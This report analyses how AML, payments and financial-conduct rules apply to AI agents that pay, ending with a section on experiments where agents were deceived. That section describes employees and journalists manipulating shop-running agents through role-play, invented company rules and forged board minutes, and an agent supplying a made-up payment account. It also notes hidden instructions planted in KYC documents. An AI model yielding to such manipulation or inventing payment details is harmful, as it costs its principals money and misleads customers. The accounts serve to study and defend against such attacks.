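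The difficult word in FATF's definition is "conducts", which FATF has long read to include actively facilitating a service. That reading can cover companies that never hold a key. Countries have adopted the definition unevenly. The EU licenses firms that transfer crypto-assets on behalf of clients. Britain's AML rules currently cover exchanges and firms that safeguard customers' assets or keys, so a British firm that only relays payments can fall outside them. A wider British regime starts in October 2027.

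### FATF's test of "control or sufficient influence"

Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of services such as trading and lending that run through smart contracts instead of a bank or broker. DeFi projects have argued for years that nobody provides these services because the code does. Operators of AI agents can make the same argument, so FATF's answer in July matters to them too.

FATF says that anyone with "control or sufficient influence" over a smart contract arrangement, meaning the power to take key decisions about it, should be licensed and carry out AML checks. It accepts that the smart contract itself is never a virtual asset service provider. If someone has control or influence but the authorities can't identify them, the rules still apply in principle, and FATF advises countries to use indirect measures instead, such as warning banks and exchanges about the project. If no one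 has such control or influence, the standards do not apply.

FATF offers twelve indicators of control. Some are visible on the blockchain:

- the power to upgrade or shut down the contracts
- the power to set fees and risk limits, or to override price data
- fees that flow to particular addresses
- the power to decide who may use the service
- voting power concentrated in a few hands, for example where fewer than 1% of wallets hold a controlling majority

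Others concern what people do off the blockchain, such as running the website or app, signing for the project's funds, employing its main developers, setting its development plans or controlling its brand.

Almost any project with active maintainers will show at least one of these indicators. FATF partly allows for this. It accepts that a disclosed emergency stop may not amount to control, and that contributing code without real power over the project does not. But it does not weight the indicators and lets each country choose its own criteria, so one project could be a VASP in France and unregulated in Singapore. FATF's report is also non-binding.

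FATF's treatment of websites and apps matters most for agents. FATF treats those who give users access to a DeFi service and actively facilitate it as virtual asset service providers (VASPs), but not dashboards that compare prices without routing orders. By analogy, an operator whose agent only reports the best exchange rate is probably outside the definition, while one whose agent also places the trade may be inside it. FATF acknowledges that countries differ on whether someone who runs an interface is a VASP if they don't control the smart contracts behind it. In Japan, an official working group suggested in December 2025 that companies whose apps connect residents to decentralised exchanges may need regulation, including customer checks.

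### How many countries apply the DeFi standards?

In its report, FATF (2026) found that 132 of 142 countries, or 93%, "have not identified" any qualifying DeFi project operating in their territory. Its press release of 21 July misstated this finding in a widely quoted figure, according to which "almost 93%" of countries, or 132 of 143, had not implemented FATF's standards for such projects.

Some countries may have found no project because they have none, rather than because they failed to apply the rules. FATF estimates that North America and Europe account for about 60% of DeFi activity, and the Middle East and Africa together for less than 10%. Better evidence of inaction is that only 26 of the 142 countries reported that they had assessed the risks of DeFi, four that they had introduced licensing or registration requirements, and two that they had actually licensed or registered a project.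 Whichever measure one uses, an operator that meets FATF's test today is unlikely to hear from a regulator about it.

### The prosecutions of mixer developers

US prosecutors have gone further than regulators by charging the developers of two crypto mixers, Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet, even though users of both kept control of their own funds. Mixers combine crypto from many users so that outsiders can't easily tell whose money went where.

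The Tornado Cash charges rest partly on 18 U.S.C. § 1960, the criminal statute against unlicensed money transmission, so they matter to people who write payment software for agents. The statute defines money transmitting to include "transferring funds on behalf of the public by any and all means". Prosecutors argued that a person can transfer something without controlling it, as a frying pan transfers heat. In 2024, Judge Katherine Polk Failla accepted that the statute does not require control and let the case go to trial.

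This is hard to reconcile with FinCEN's guidance. Before the indictment in the Samourai case, FinCEN staff told prosecutors that the guidance suggested the app was not a money transmitter, because it never took custody of users' coins. Prosecutors disclosed this in 2025, and the defendants later pleaded guilty, so no appeal court has resolved the conflict.

The main cases had reached these points by the dates given:

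- **Roman Storm (Tornado Cash, US).** In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. In March 2026 prosecutors sought a second trial on the two undecided charges.
- **Roman Semenov (Tornado Cash, US).** Prosecutors charged Semenov alongside Storm in 2023 but had not arrested Semenov by the time of Storm's trial.
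- **Alexey Pertsev (Tornado Cash, Netherlands).** A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and imposed a sentence of five years and four months. Pertsev appealed, and left custody under electronic monitoring in February 2025.
- **Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill (Samourai Wallet, US).** Both pleaded guilty in July 2025 to a conspiracy that involved transmitting money they knew to be criminal. In November 2025 Rodriguez received five years in prison and Hill four.

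The Justice Department has since narrowed its policy. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He said the department would not bring new charges of knowingly transmitting criminal money where software is truly decentralised, only automates transactions between users and gives no third party custody and control of their funds. The policy reassures honest developers, but a later administration can withdraw it and defendants can't enforce it in court. In July 2025 the House of Representatives voted to include protection for developers who don't control users' funds in its main crypto bill.

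The mixer cases are also an imperfect guide to agents. Prosecutors presented evidence that the developers knew criminals were using their software, and Samourai's founders had promoted theirs to such users. A developer who publishes a general tool for paying invoices is in a much safer position. But Judge Failla's reading of "transferring" applies beyond mixers and regardless of motive, so it could cover a company that relays other people's payments.

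### Four designs for an agent that pays

The table applies these tests to four common designs. It covers KYC and AML duties only, since sanctions law applies to all four.

| Design | United States | UK and EU |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passes the user's card token to a shop | Not regulated | Probably not regulated, though some would call it payment initiation |
| The operator pools customers' funds and pays from the pool | Regulated, with narrow exceptions | Regulated if it only pays bills; possibly exempt if it buys goods for customers |
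| Published code runs in the user's own wallet | Not regulated under FinCEN's guidance | Not regulated |
| A service checks and submits signed stablecoin payments | Probably not regulated if it can't redirect the money | Uncertain in the EU; probably not regulated in the UK before October 2027 |

**Card tokens.** A card token is a substitute for a card number, often limited to one shop or amount. When an agent gives a shop the token, the shop's payment provider collects the money through the card network, and the operator never receives it. Under the American rules, the operator provides a communication service.

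In the UK and the EU, whether the company is regulated depends on who initiates the payment. For card payments, the better view is that the shop does, through its own provider, just as it does when a browser fills in a saved card number. Regulators have generally treated phone wallets that pass on card details as technical services. The opposing argument is that the agent initiates the payment because it chose the purchase and released the token. Participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable said the regulations cover initiating payment instructions, but they did not distinguish cards from bank transfers. If the agent instead orders a transfer from the user's bank, there is little doubt that the agent initiates the payment.

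**Pooled funds.** Suppose 500 customers each deposit $200 with an operator, whose agents then spend the $100,000 on their behalf. The operator accepts money from some people and transmits it to others, so it is a money transmitter in the US. The payment processor exception rarely applies, because it requires an agreement with the seller and these agents buy from shops that have no agreement with the operator. An operator that bought the goods itself and resold them to its customers would be a merchant rather than a money transmitter, but it would then be liable as a merchant for faulty products.

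British and European law exempts a "commercial agent" that has authority to negotiate or conclude purchases on behalf of the buyer only, even if it holds the buyer's money. The exemption was written for human agents, but an operator whose software concludes purchases for its customers seems to fit its wording. The operator would lose the exemption if it also acted for the shops. An operator that only pays invoices does not negotiate or conclude purchases, so it needs authorisation. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the exemption covers agents that click "buy" at a listed price, and the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would narrow it by requiring real room to negotiate.

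A developer who publishes an agent that users install and connect to their own wallets has supplied a tool. FinCEN's guidance distinguishes suppliers of software from people who transmit money, and FATF does not apply its standards to software. The result changes if the developer also hosts a service that stores users' keys. Automatic updates are less clear. A developer who can replace the code on every user's machine could in theory redirect users' money, and FATF lists the power to upgrade among its signs of control. Treating every software update as custody seems excessive, but a developer can avoid the question by letting users approve updates.

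**Signed stablecoin payments.** Agents often pay for data through a protocol called x402. The agent signs an authorisation that fixes the amount and recipient. A company called a facilitator then checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain, usually paying the network fee. The facilitator can refuse or delay a payment but can't send the money elsewhere. Mondaq's *Activating HTTP 402* describes significant open questions about how existing law applies to such payments.

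Three of FinCEN's four factors favour the facilitator, because the payer owns the stablecoins, keeps them in the payer's own wallet and alone can decide where they go. The fourth, about direct dealing with the blockchain, counts against it. FinCEN would probably not treat the facilitator as a money transmitter. But a facilitator transfers funds for the public in the ordinary sense, which is enough on Judge Failla's reading of § 1960. It also seems a very clear case of what FATF calls active facilitation.

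The EU is the riskiest place to run a facilitator. EU law regulates the transfer of crypto-assets on behalf of clients. The European Banking Authority's position is that transferring the main kind of regulated stablecoin for clients is also a payment service, which has required separate authorisation since March 2026. A facilitator can argue that it resembles the computers that confirm blockchain transactions, which the EU rules don't cover. That argument is weaker if the facilitator has contracts with the shops and charges them for each payment.

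All of this assumes that the money goes straight from payer to payee. A facilitator that receives the stablecoins first, or converts them into dollars for the shop, is a money transmitter in the US. It can't use the payment processor exception because a public blockchain is open to everyone.

### A proposal to divide the duties among three tiers

In their security survey, Mao and colleagues propose a way to divide these duties. The deployer, the person or company that starts an agent, would prove its legal identity at deployment and link that identity to the agent's digital identifier. The infrastructure operator would monitor transactions and file reports. The agent itself would have no regulatory status. According to the survey, the operator would have this role because FATF's definition would make it a VASP responsible for every agent on its platform.

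The treatment of the agent is correct under current law, but the rest describes what the law might become. No general rule in the US, the UK or the EU requires people to prove their identity before running an agent. A regulated operator must identify its customers, but a developer who runs an open-source agent with its own wallet at home has no operator to report to.

The deployer may also be the wrong party to identify. If a company deploys 10,000 agents for 10,000 customers, checking the deployer identifies the company but not the customers whose money is moving. The proposal would work better if it required identifying each agent's principal.

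The term "infrastructure operator" is also too broad. A company that holds agents' keys is a VASP, but a cloud host, model provider or blockchain node operator generally isn't. FATF excludes infrastructure providers unless they also provide VASP services. Mao and colleagues also propose that the operator file currency transaction reports, which cover transactions in physical cash.

The proposal's advantage as policy is that a platform running thousands of agents can see them acting together, which no single bank can. But participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable worried that compliance costs will fall on the few firms that regulators can already reach, while the technology companies around them stay unregulated. The three-tier model would ease that problem, but only if legislators first defined which platforms it covers.

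### The travel rule

Once an operator becomes a VASP, it must also follow the "travel rule". FATF's seventh update on countries' crypto regulation (FATF, 2026) describes this as a duty to obtain, hold and transmit specified details of the payer and payee when making a transfer. Banks have had a similar duty for wire transfers for decades. When an agent makes a payment, the name sent with it should be the principal's, because the principal is the customer. The operator could usefully add the agent's identifier, but should not send it in place of the principal's name.

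The travel rule requires American firms to pass on sender and recipient details for transfers of $3,000 or more. EU crypto firms must do so for transfers of any size, and above €1,000 they must also check that a customer who uses a self-custody wallet controls it. The rule will therefore cover an agent's purchases of a few cents in the EU but not in the US.

Of the 109 countries that answered FATF's question about the rule in 2026, 91 had passed a law to implement it, but 55 of those 91 had not yet issued a finding or taken any other supervisory action over compliance. When a firm does send the details, the receiving firm may also have no system to accept them.

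The rule does not apply to a payment between two self-custody wallets, because no firm takes part. No one is responsible for reporting suspicious transfers of this kind, which FATF calls a "structural gap".

### What stablecoin issuers must block

The stablecoin's issuer can still intervene in such a payment, because it can usually freeze its coins in anybody's wallet. The GENIUS Act requires licensed American issuers to have that ability. In April, FinCEN and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) published a proposal on issuers' AML and sanctions programmes. The proposal, which is still pending, would extend the use of freezes well beyond an issuer's own customers.

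According to a Sullivan & Cromwell memorandum on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), the proposal would require customer due diligence and suspicious activity reports only when an issuer deals with someone directly, so the issuer would not have to identify everyone who holds its coins. The duty to "block, freeze, and reject" unlawful transactions would also cover transfers between people who are not dealing directly with the issuer.

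The duty comes mainly from lawful orders and sanctions law. A lawful order, such as a seizure warrant, may require an issuer to freeze coins or "burn" them, which permanently removes them from circulation. Under sanctions law, the agencies reason that an issuer controls its coins through the smart contract wherever they are, so it provides a forbidden service if it lets a sanctioned person trade them. The issuer is liable even if it doesn't know it is doing so.

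This is easy to apply when the wallet's address is on OFAC's list. According to the memorandum, it is unclear how an issuer could recognise a sanctioned person who uses an unlisted wallet. Issuers will probably buy blockchain analysis and freeze wallets on suspicion, since they face penalties for missing a sanctioned holder and few consequences for freezing an innocent person's wallet.

An agent that trades with hundreds of unknown wallets a day is more likely than a person to receive money with a suspicious history. If the issuer then freezes the agent's wallet, the principal has no account with the issuer and may struggle to prove who owns the money. A business can limit the damage by keeping small balances in its agents' wallets and recording which wallets belong to it.

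Criminals have already looked for ways around stablecoin freezes. FATF describes a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, the group launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. An agent told to accept "any dollar stablecoin" could end up holding this one, so principals should list the coins their agents may accept.

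## What do regulators expect of firms that use or serve AI agents?

Financial regulators have written few new rules for AI agents. Most have told firms that their existing duties still apply when software does the work, and have then published guidance on what that means. A regulator can fine a bank for breaking a rule, but not merely for departing from guidance or disregarding a speech. However, it may later ask why the bank failed to foresee a problem that the regulator had described in public.

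The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said the most about agents, nearly all of it since July 2026.

### The Mills Review

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study Sheldon Mills led for the FCA's board on how AI could change retail finance by 2030, places uses of AI on a scale by what the human still does. At one end, a person uses AI as a tool. Further along, the AI recommends and the person decides, or the AI prepares an action and the person authorises it. At the far end, the AI acts continuously within agreed limits while the person watches the results. One agent can sit at two points on this scale. The small company's invoice agent prepares larger bills for the owner to approve but pays those under £1,000 by itself.

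Mills expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous. According to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the review, how much autonomy a firm can allow will depend on the risk of the activity, the strength of the firm's governance and whether a decision can be reversed. Payments are hard to reverse, since money sent instantly to a fraudster is usually gone by the time anyone complains.

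One of the review's seven main recommendations is that the FCA should lay the foundations for "agentic finance" by clarifying how agents are authorised, identified and held accountable. Freshfields reports that Mills found two approaches the most viable. One is a "trusted agent protocol" that firms would follow when they design and deploy agents. The other is to include standards for agents in Open Finance, the planned extension of bank-data sharing to other financial products. The FCA could pursue both.

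Either approach would have to deal with identity. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says the review separates the digital identity of the human principal from an "Agent ID" for the software, so that a firm can tell who is acting, for whom and with what authority. The UK does not define agent identity. Companies have begun to set their own standards for particular uses, and Mills warns that these may not work with one another.

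Mills also recommended that, within three to six months, the FCA begin reviewing general-purpose AI tools outside the regulatory perimeter (the boundary between regulated and unregulated business). In the consumer research for Mills's own review, about 26% of people trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few realised that the formal routes to compensation would not apply.

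These recommendations to the FCA's board are not binding, and Freshfields notes that several of the larger ones would need further consultation before taking effect. Industry respondents to Mills wanted to know how to apply existing rules and did not ask for new ones. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, had argued that even guidance should not come prematurely and that regulators should concentrate on "specific points of genuine uncertainty". Whether a bank may rely on an instruction from a customer's agent is surely one such point.

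### The FCA's plan and its November expectations

The FCA's next step came in October, around the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026) by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) says the planned framework will cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. These subjects largely follow Mills's recommendation. The FCA says its general policy is not to introduce extra regulations for AI, so the framework will probably interpret existing duties rather than add to them.

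The FCA gave firms something more usable on 24 November when it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes these expectations in detail.

A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for what its agents do, whether the firm built the system or bought it. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks this creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress. These expectations are interpretations of binding rules, the most important of which is the Consumer Duty. It requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives. For payment services, the duty also protects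 very small businesses, including the company with the invoice agent.

The more novel part concerns customers who send agents of their own. As Albu reports, the FCA expects firms to have answers to four questions:

- Does an instruction come from a person or from an agent?
- What has the customer consented to?
- How far does the agent's authority extend?
- Where can the customer turn for help after a mistake?

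Each of these is harder than it sounds. If an agent logs in through the bank's ordinary website with its owner's password, the bank sees a correct password and perhaps unusually fast typing. The owner's consent may exist only in a contract with the agent's operator, and the bank has never read that contract. The £1,000 limit on the invoice agent is probably a setting in the operator's software, and the bank won't know about it unless someone tells it. For now a bank can ask its customers whether they use agents and what limits they have set, but it has no standard way to check the answers.

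The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. It leaves the decision to them, but under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank may not refuse an authorised payment order that meets all the conditions in the customer's contract, unless the payment would be unlawful. A bank that doesn't want to accept agents' payments therefore needs to say so in its account terms in advance.

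The FCA has separate guidance for consumers. *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the guidance describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction or letting the agent work within preset limits. The guidance also encourages people to find out what protection they would have if a transaction went wrong. A week later, the FCA outlined good and poor practice for firms and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). A sensible design adds a daily limit to a per-payment cap like the small company's.

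### Technology companies and authorisation

In its November statement, the FCA is blunter with technology companies, saying that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. It points out that Parliament, not the regulator, sets the boundary of what needs authorisation. Payment services, financial promotions, credit broking, financial advice and authorised information services may all require it. The FCA says it will use its powers to intervene against unauthorised services if necessary.

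The British rules on payment initiation already applied to operators, whatever they called themselves. The FCA adds a warning that a product can become regulated after launch. According to Business Quarter, an application that begins by presenting financial information may later gain functions that bring it within the rules, so the company has to reassess the product as it changes.

Suppose a general assistant that explains how savings accounts work gains the ability to read the user's bank balances, which is a regulated information service in the UK. A later update lets it move money between accounts, which adds payment initiation. The user may see only an improved product, but each update adds an activity that needs authorisation, and providing payment services without it is a criminal offence. Developers who release new features every few weeks need a lawyer to help decide which ones to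 switch on for British users.

The FCA also expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information and advice their models produce, and to back those disclaimers with operational safeguards. A disclaimer is useful to someone deciding how far to trust an answer, but it would not help a company that goes on to make the payment.

The regulator helps firms test products through its AI Lab and plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology providers and policymakers. It also intends to keep assessing services delivered through agents after launch, which is wise because the underlying models change quickly.

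### When should a human approve?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has concentrated on human approval. In June, it published draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which offered financial institutions a "menu" of 12 practices in areas including governance, data, testing, outside suppliers and human oversight. The FSB's decisions are not legally binding, and the draft stated that it was not intended to set an international standard. It advised larger and more complex institutions to adopt more robust practices than small ones.

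The draft asked for human oversight that suits the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use. A person can't usefully check ten thousand decisions a day, and The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interpreted the draft's approach as shaped by such limits on human review at scale.

The final guidance, published on 15 October, puts more emphasis on human control than the draft did. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, the main addition is that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, with more intensive oversight where the risk is higher. The FSB said it had strengthened this part after feedback, and because more institutions wanted to adopt agents, which carry distinct risks.

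It also removed a guideline that institutions should treat AI as "synthetic employees". Firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This was a good change, because a manager who has watched a clerk handle invoices well for six months can reasonably check less of that clerk's work, but an agent with the same record may still fail on the first invoice that contains a hidden instruction. Every other copy of the agent may fail on it too.

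The payment amount alone is a poor trigger for human review, because a fraudster who knows the threshold will stay under it. For an agent that pays bills, a new payee or a change in a known supplier's bank details is a better sign that someone should look. Too many triggers bring back the problem in the June draft. An owner who has to approve 400 bills a month will soon approve them without reading, but might give some attention to 20 unusual ones. According to Freshfields, Mills makes a related point about banks' own staff, that human review is effective only if reviewers have the right information and can question what the AI has produced.

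### The United States, the EU, Singapore and Hong Kong

American bank regulators have so far left AI agents out of their guidance on "model risk", where many banks would have looked first. Model risk is the danger that a bank relies on a quantitative model that is wrong or that it misuses. The guidance dates from 2011 and asks banks to test their models, have independent staff challenge them and monitor them in use. The regulators excluded agentic AI when they revised it in 2026.

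There is a reasonable case for excluding agents from model-risk guidance, which works best on something like a credit score, where the model takes the same inputs each time and produces a number that the bank can later compare with what happened. An agent chooses its own steps and may choose different ones the next time. A bank that uses agents must still operate safely and follow the AML rules, but it now has to decide for itself how much testing is enough. Large banks will probably apply the old model-risk methods anyway, and small ones may wait.

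In September, the agencies issued a proposal on third-party risk, the risk a bank takes on through its outside suppliers. This proposal may matter more in practice, since most banks rent their AI models from someone else. Under the agencies' existing guidance, from 2023, hiring a supplier does not reduce the bank's own responsibility.

The EU relies on binding law that is mostly not about agents. Its AI Act regulates systems by their use and has no separate category for agents. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the Act has created uncertainty about how the EU will treat agents in finance. The article also reports that British banks were ahead of their European rivals in trying out agents for customer-facing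 tasks, partly because the FCA lets firms experiment in a supervised sandbox and test new applications live.

Singapore has addressed AI agents explicitly. In November 2025 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. The guidelines would cover AI agents. Breaching such guidelines is not an offence, but the authority considers compliance when it assesses a firm's risk. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in all industries. It advises organisations to restrict which tools and data an agent can reach, and to require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions.

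The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has set out its expectations on AI in circulars to banks. In August 2024, it said that it expected banks using generative AI in customer services to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of deployment. The following month, it told banks to study whether AI could improve their monitoring for suspicious transactions and to submit their plans. Other regulators were still discussing whether to allow AI in AML work at the time.

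| Authority | Position relevant to agents | Force |
|---|---|---|
| FCA (UK) | Expectations for firms, technology providers and platforms, November 2026 | Guidance on how binding rules apply |
| FCA (UK) | Plan for a framework on agentic finance, October 2026 | A plan; no rule yet |
| Mills Review (UK) | Seven recommendations, July 2026 | Advice to the FCA's board |
| FSB (international) | Risk-based triggers for human approval, October 2026 | Voluntary |
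| US bank regulators | Agentic AI left out of revised model-risk guidance; proposal on third-party risk, September 2026 | Guidance and a proposal |
| EU | AI Act; limits on automated decisions in the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation | Binding; most of the AML regulation applies from July 2027 |
| Singapore | Proposed AI risk guidelines, November 2025; framework for agentic AI, January 2026 | Guidelines without the force of law; voluntary framework |
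| Hong Kong | Circulars on generative AI and on AI in AML monitoring, 2024 | Supervisory expectations for banks |

### Agents that do KYC work inside firms

Regulated firms also use AI for their own customer checks. In its June draft, the FSB reported that payment companies had gone especially far in using AI to take on new customers and carry out KYC. Banks have been more cautious about letting it make core financial decisions. The Star describes similar caution with agents. JPMorgan and other American banks were using them for back-office work, while NatWest was testing them to investigate and analyse complaints.

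Checking a corporate customer suits an AI agent because the work is long and mostly reading. When a company applies for an account, the agent can extract the directors' names from the registration documents, trace the chain of shareholders through several registers, screen each person against sanctions lists and search the news for allegations. It then drafts a file with a suggested risk rating for an analyst, who reviews it and decides. A carefully designed agent attaches the source of each fact, so the analyst can check the ownership chain without rebuilding it.

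The FSB says financial institutions have reported improvements in both the accuracy and the speed of KYC checks. The gain in speed is plausible, but an accuracy figure can mislead because launderers are rare. If one applicant in a thousand is a launderer, software that approves everybody is 99.9% accurate but catches no launderers. A firm should measure separately how many bad applicants the agent approves and how many honest ones it rejects. It can do this by running the agent on closed cases where the answer is known, and by submitting invented applicants with faults that a good analyst would catch.

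Mills sets a similar standard for AI that fights fraud. As Freshfields summarises it, firms should be able to show that the system improves on their existing controls, keeps working as criminals adapt and leaves humans in meaningful control of decisions that affect fairness or could harm customers. Mills also warns that a badly governed system may create false assurance or overwhelm the people meant to oversee it with useless alerts.

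Automated screening can fail for years without anyone noticing, and the firm using it can be fined for the failure. In January 2023 Starling, a British digital bank, discovered that its automated system had since 2017 been checking customers against only a fraction of the names on the full sanctions list. The FCA fined it about £29 million in 2024 for this and other failings. Starling's software was not an AI agent, but an agent might make such a fault harder to spot, because it can write a fluent explanation for every customer it wrongly clears. Firms therefore need to test what data the agent could access as well as what it concluded.

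This work also has its own security problem. The applicant supplies many of the documents that the agent reads, so a criminal can include instructions to the agent in text that a human reviewer might never see.

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, most of which takes effect in July 2027, will allow firms to use AI to decide whether to accept a customer, or how thoroughly to check one, only with "meaningful human intervention". Customers will be able to get an explanation of such a decision and challenge it, except where a suspicious activity report is involved. The regulation also bars firms from outsourcing certain decisions, including whether to take on a customer, so a European bank that buys a vendor's KYC agent can't leave that decision to the vendor.

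In the UK, a regulated firm generally has to appoint a nominated officer who considers staff's suspicions and decides whether to report them to the authorities. An agent can gather the evidence and draft the report, but the officer must still form a view rather than sign whatever the software produces. American banks must also name at least one individual to run their AML programme day to day.

### Why banks block outside agents

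Some banks have answered the FCA's question about accepting agents by excluding them. A bank can do this by using software that detects automated logins, prohibiting password sharing in its account terms, or requiring a human to confirm each step.

Banks have a strong security argument for blocking agents that log in with their owners' passwords. To the bank, such a login looks much like a thief using a stolen password, and banks have spent years teaching customers never to share their passwords. A password also usually gives access to the whole account, so the bank can't hold the agent to the limits its owner intended.

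Liability gives banks another reason to require human confirmation. Freshfields reports Mills's prediction that a firm will probably require it at each step if the firm cannot clearly allocate responsibility for losses caused by an outside agent. Mills regards this as friction that stops firms from giving agents more autonomy, but it is also a rational response from a bank that might otherwise have to pay for another company's mistake.

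Critics object that blocking protects incumbents, and the review contains good evidence of a motive. British savers keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts, and few people switch providers. An agent that checked rates every night and moved money to the best account would change that. Paying one percentage point more to keep those deposits would cost banks about £3 billion a year. Mills suggests that if enough people delegated their finances to agents, money could move continuously and change how banks price savings accounts.

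Banks reply, fairly, that the newcomers may not increase competition. Whoever controls the assistant may decide which products customers see and how they are ranked, and could earn commissions for steering customers towards some of them. A saver who leaves a big bank on the advice of an assistant owned by an even bigger technology company may therefore not gain much freedom. Mills recognises this danger, as well as the complaint that regulated firms have obligations that AI platforms with similar influence do not.

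British and EU law already partly solves this. A bank must give authorised payment initiation providers access to customers' online payment accounts. It may refuse only for justified and documented reasons relating to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and must notify its regulator when it does. So a bank can turn away an agent that types in its owner's password, but it would struggle to justify a blanket ban on agents that connect through an authorised provider. The right of access covers payment accounts but not every savings product, which limits what an agent can do about that £300 billion.

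American customers have less to rely on. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule that would have required banks to share customers' data with companies the customers authorised. Banks sued the day it came out, and in 2025 the bureau began to rewrite it.

One way to judge why a bank refuses outside agents is to look at how it treats its own assistant. A bank that refuses all automated payments over a certain size, including its own assistant's, is probably worried about fraud. If it lets its own assistant move money freely but refuses an outside agent with verified authority and the same limits, the security argument is much weaker. Few outside agents can yet prove their authority in a way banks can check, so Mills's proposal for a common protocol matters to competition as well as safety.

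## How have AI agents been deceived in transactions?

Most known cases of someone deceiving an AI agent in a transaction come from experiments. Some used real goods and money and caused small losses, while others simulated the shops and payments. Criminals have run real scams that reached people through AI tools. But there is still little public evidence of criminals stealing from deployed payment agents, so nobody knows how often it happens.

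The agents in these cases were wrong about who was speaking, what a document proved, whether a shop was genuine, or what their own instructions were. A defence against one of these mistakes may not work against another. For example, a filter that looks for hidden commands in invoices will pass an invoice that has none, even if the supplier doesn't exist.

### Mistakes about who is speaking

In Project Vend, a staged test in 2025, the AI developer Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let an agent run a small shop selling real goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the chat service Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom set out to make the agent misbehave.

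In the first phase, Claudius ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Anthropic reports that employees talked it into providing numerous discount codes and that it gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When one employee asked why it gave staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end the discount codes, but it offered them again within days. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up, so false payment details can come from an honest seller's agent as well as from a fraudster.

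Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a staff vote during the experiment's second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The vote was to name a second agent, which would be the shop's chief executive. An employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague, and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. The people running the experiment had to take back control.

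In the vote, Claudius treated one employee's message about what many others wanted as if it came from all of them. Nobody lost anything, but the same mistake by a payment agent could be expensive. A fraudster who writes "the finance director has approved this" is relying on that mistake.

Anthropic then had the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in its newsroom. The machine arrived in mid-November 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, described the three-week trial in an article that To Vima republished.

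The first version, again on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, told it that it was breaking a company rule and must stop charging. No such rule existed, but Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

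### Mistakes about what a document proves

After a week, the newsroom received a second version that used Sonnet 4.5 and had the chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, supervise Claudius. For a while the agents refused price cuts and special requests. Long then showed Claudius a PDF that purportedly proved the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring fun to the newspaper's staff. She also forged minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, and after the two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted it and everything was free again.

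The forgery was crude, and Stern calls it obviously AI-generated. It succeeded because neither agent looked for evidence outside the documents. They could have checked Delaware's register of companies, and Claudius could have asked the supposed board members, who were in the same Slack channel. The documents were also suspicious because they removed the authority of the one party responsible for refusing requests.

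Seymour was a weak safeguard because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic had already seen this weakness in its own office. After Seymour arrived there, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled, and Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

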